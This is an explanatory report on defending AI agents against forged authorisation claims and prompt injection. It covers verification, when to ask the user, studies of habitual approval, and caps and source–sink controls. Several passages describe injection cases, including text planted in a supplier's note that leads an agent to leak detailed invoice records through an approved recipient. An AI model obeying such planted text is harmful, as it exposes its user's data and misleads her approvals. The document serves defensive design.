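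### Checking identities and records

Verification can help an agent distinguish two situations that otherwise look identical. Suppose 90% of colleagues' genuine messages have a valid digital signature, and attackers get one on 5% of their forgeries by taking over accounts. The distance between the two situations is then 0.85. An agent that acts only on signed messages accepts 5% of forgeries and rejects 10% of genuine messages, so its error rates add up to 15%.

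A signature confirms only which account sent a message. To verify the claim in the message, the agent can look up a record, such as the department head's approval of a refund, as long as people claiming refunds cannot edit that record.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian include a budget for verification in their model, since an agent can't check everything. The agent should use that budget to check claims that could change its decision. An agent that is only writing a summary, for example, doesn't need to check whether its user has authorised replies.

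Many agreements leave no record. If the user told her colleague at the airport gate that her agent could confirm receipt, the two of them may be the only people who know. The agent can believe the colleague, disbelieve him or ask the user.

### When a question is worth its cost

Hossain and colleagues give a rule for when to ask. Let $e$ be the agent's chance of being wrong if it decides alone, $\kappa$ the cost of a question, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that the answer is wrong. The cost is measured in wrong decisions, so $\kappa = 0.05$ means that 20 questions are as bad as one error. Asking and then following the answer has an expected cost of $\kappa + \varepsilon$, so the agent should ask when

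$$\kappa + \varepsilon < e.$$

Suppose the agent is 70% sure that a change of preference is genuine. A wrong decision has a loss of 1, asking a question has a loss of 0.05, and 8% of answers are wrong. The expected loss is 0.30 if the agent decides alone and 0.13 if it asks, so it should ask. If it were 95% sure, the expected loss of deciding alone would be 0.05, so it should not ask.

In their benchmark, the researchers estimated the burden of asking a question at 0.094 and the error rate of simulated users' answers at 0.08. Together these come to 0.174, about half the estimated error of 0.332 for deciding from age and channel alone. They present this comparison as illustrative because they measured the burden of asking on a different scale from the errors.

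The rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but in the contract emails one is worse than the other. The table shows the expected loss of each action when the agent assigns a probability of 14% or 51% to the user wanting replies sent. It uses the earlier losses for a summary, an unsent draft and a reply, and a loss of 0.1 for asking a question.

| Choice | Probability 14% | Probability 51% |
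|---|---|---|
| Summarise only | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Summarise and save an unsent draft | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Summarise and reply | 7.74 | 4.41 |
| Ask, if answers are always right | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ask, if 2% of answers are wrong | 0.26 | 0.20 |

If the user always answers correctly, the agent should ask in both cases. If 2% of her answers are wrong, it should ask only at 51%. At 14%, the cautious option of writing a summary is already fairly safe, and a mistaken "yes" would make the agent send a reply it would otherwise have withheld.

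The proof also assumes that answers are equally reliable whether a claim is genuine or forged, and that the attacker can't corrupt them. Studies of real users give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Users who approve out of habit

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command.

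The testers refused these commands only 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. This gap is very large, even allowing for two limitations. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default.

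Suppose the user in the contract-email example approved unwanted replies as often as the testers approved dangerous commands, about 86% of the time. At a probability of 51%, asking her would have an expected loss of about 3.9, compared with 0.51 for writing only a summary. Asking is a poor safeguard if the user says yes to almost everything. It is unclear how much an automated check would help, because an unwanted contract confirmation looks much more ordinary than a dangerous command.

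Users pay more attention to some questions than to others. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, but only 3% of its individual requests. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is unsafe. Still, the difference suggests that the agent should ask once what the user wants done with her contract emails instead of asking before each message.

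*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts were uninformative, for example because they showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

### When a deceived agent writes the question

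An agent that has accepted a false claim may repeat it when asking the user for approval. Suppose it asks the user whether to send the confirmation she agreed on with the contracts department. She may assume that she agreed to something and forgot, and say yes. The agent could ask a better question by including that she asked only for a summary, that a named sender says she has authorised replies, and that it has no record of this.

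In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how well people notice that their agent has been deceived. They had 303 people carry out realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that attackers had manipulated through corrupted documents, memories or tools. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed anything unusual. An alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious raised this to 25.0%, but a real system would first have to detect the suspicious output.

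The results suggest that a user won't reliably correct a false account from an agent she trusts. However, the participants weren't asked what they had authorised, and people presumably know their own wishes better than they know whether a CV contains hidden text.

What the agent includes in its question can help the user spot an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells her agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the detailed records into a file, and the agent then asks her whether it can send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a question that shows only the next action gives her no reason to refuse.

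Their alternative prompt quotes her original restriction, gives the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect of the agent's steps. Software outside the agent records the agent's actions, so the prompt does not depend on the agent's account. They tested four versions on 80 volunteers, who each judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
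|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People approved clearly fewer unsafe requests when the prompt showed them the relevant facts. Whether organising those facts helped further is less certain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference between the last two versions runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than users who see a forged request once a month. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

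The software that writes such a prompt also has to detect the problem. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 steps that broke a user's restrictions. Tracing where a file came from won't always reveal that a sender has lied about an agreement, but the prompt could at least show the user that the claim came from the sender.

### Limiting the damage

Neither the agent nor its user will catch every forgery, so a designer can also limit the effects of a successful one. OpenAI recommended this approach in March 2026, arguing that recognising malicious text is the same problem as detecting a lie, and that a filter often lacks the context to do it.

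OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Customers may threaten the worker or lie about a missing refund. The employer trains its staff but still expects some lies to work, so its software caps how much the worker can refund and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends building into an AI agent the controls that a person in the same job would have.

A cap can change what the agent should do with doubtful evidence. In the refund example, where a wrongful payment was nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, paying every request was better than refusing every request only if at most 10% were forged. If a cap made a wrongful payment only three times as bad, the agent could pay every request as long as at most 25% were forged. But genuine claims above the cap would have to wait for a person.

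OpenAI also uses source–sink analysis, an idea from security engineering. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to a third party. Since a useful agent has to read text by strangers, the sink is often easier to control. An agent summarising contract emails could work without its sending tool, and a false claim of permission could then at worst produce a misleading summary.

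OpenAI applies this approach in ChatGPT with a safeguard called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. The safeguard then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and prompts the agent to find another way. OpenAI says this is rarely necessary because its models usually refuse such attacks, but it gives no success rate for the safeguard. Asking rarely, and showing the user exactly what would be sent, should avoid some of the problems with frequent, vague requests for permission.

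When OpenAI made a similar comparison with scams and social engineering in December 2025, The Decoder called it misleading. The comparison does fail in one important way, because a message that fools one copy of an agent may fool every copy, while a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next. An attacker can also test thousands of versions of the message in private first. A cap on each refund would do little against someone who collects a thousand small ones, so companies that use many copies of an agent also need limits on the copies' combined actions, such as a cap on total daily refunds.
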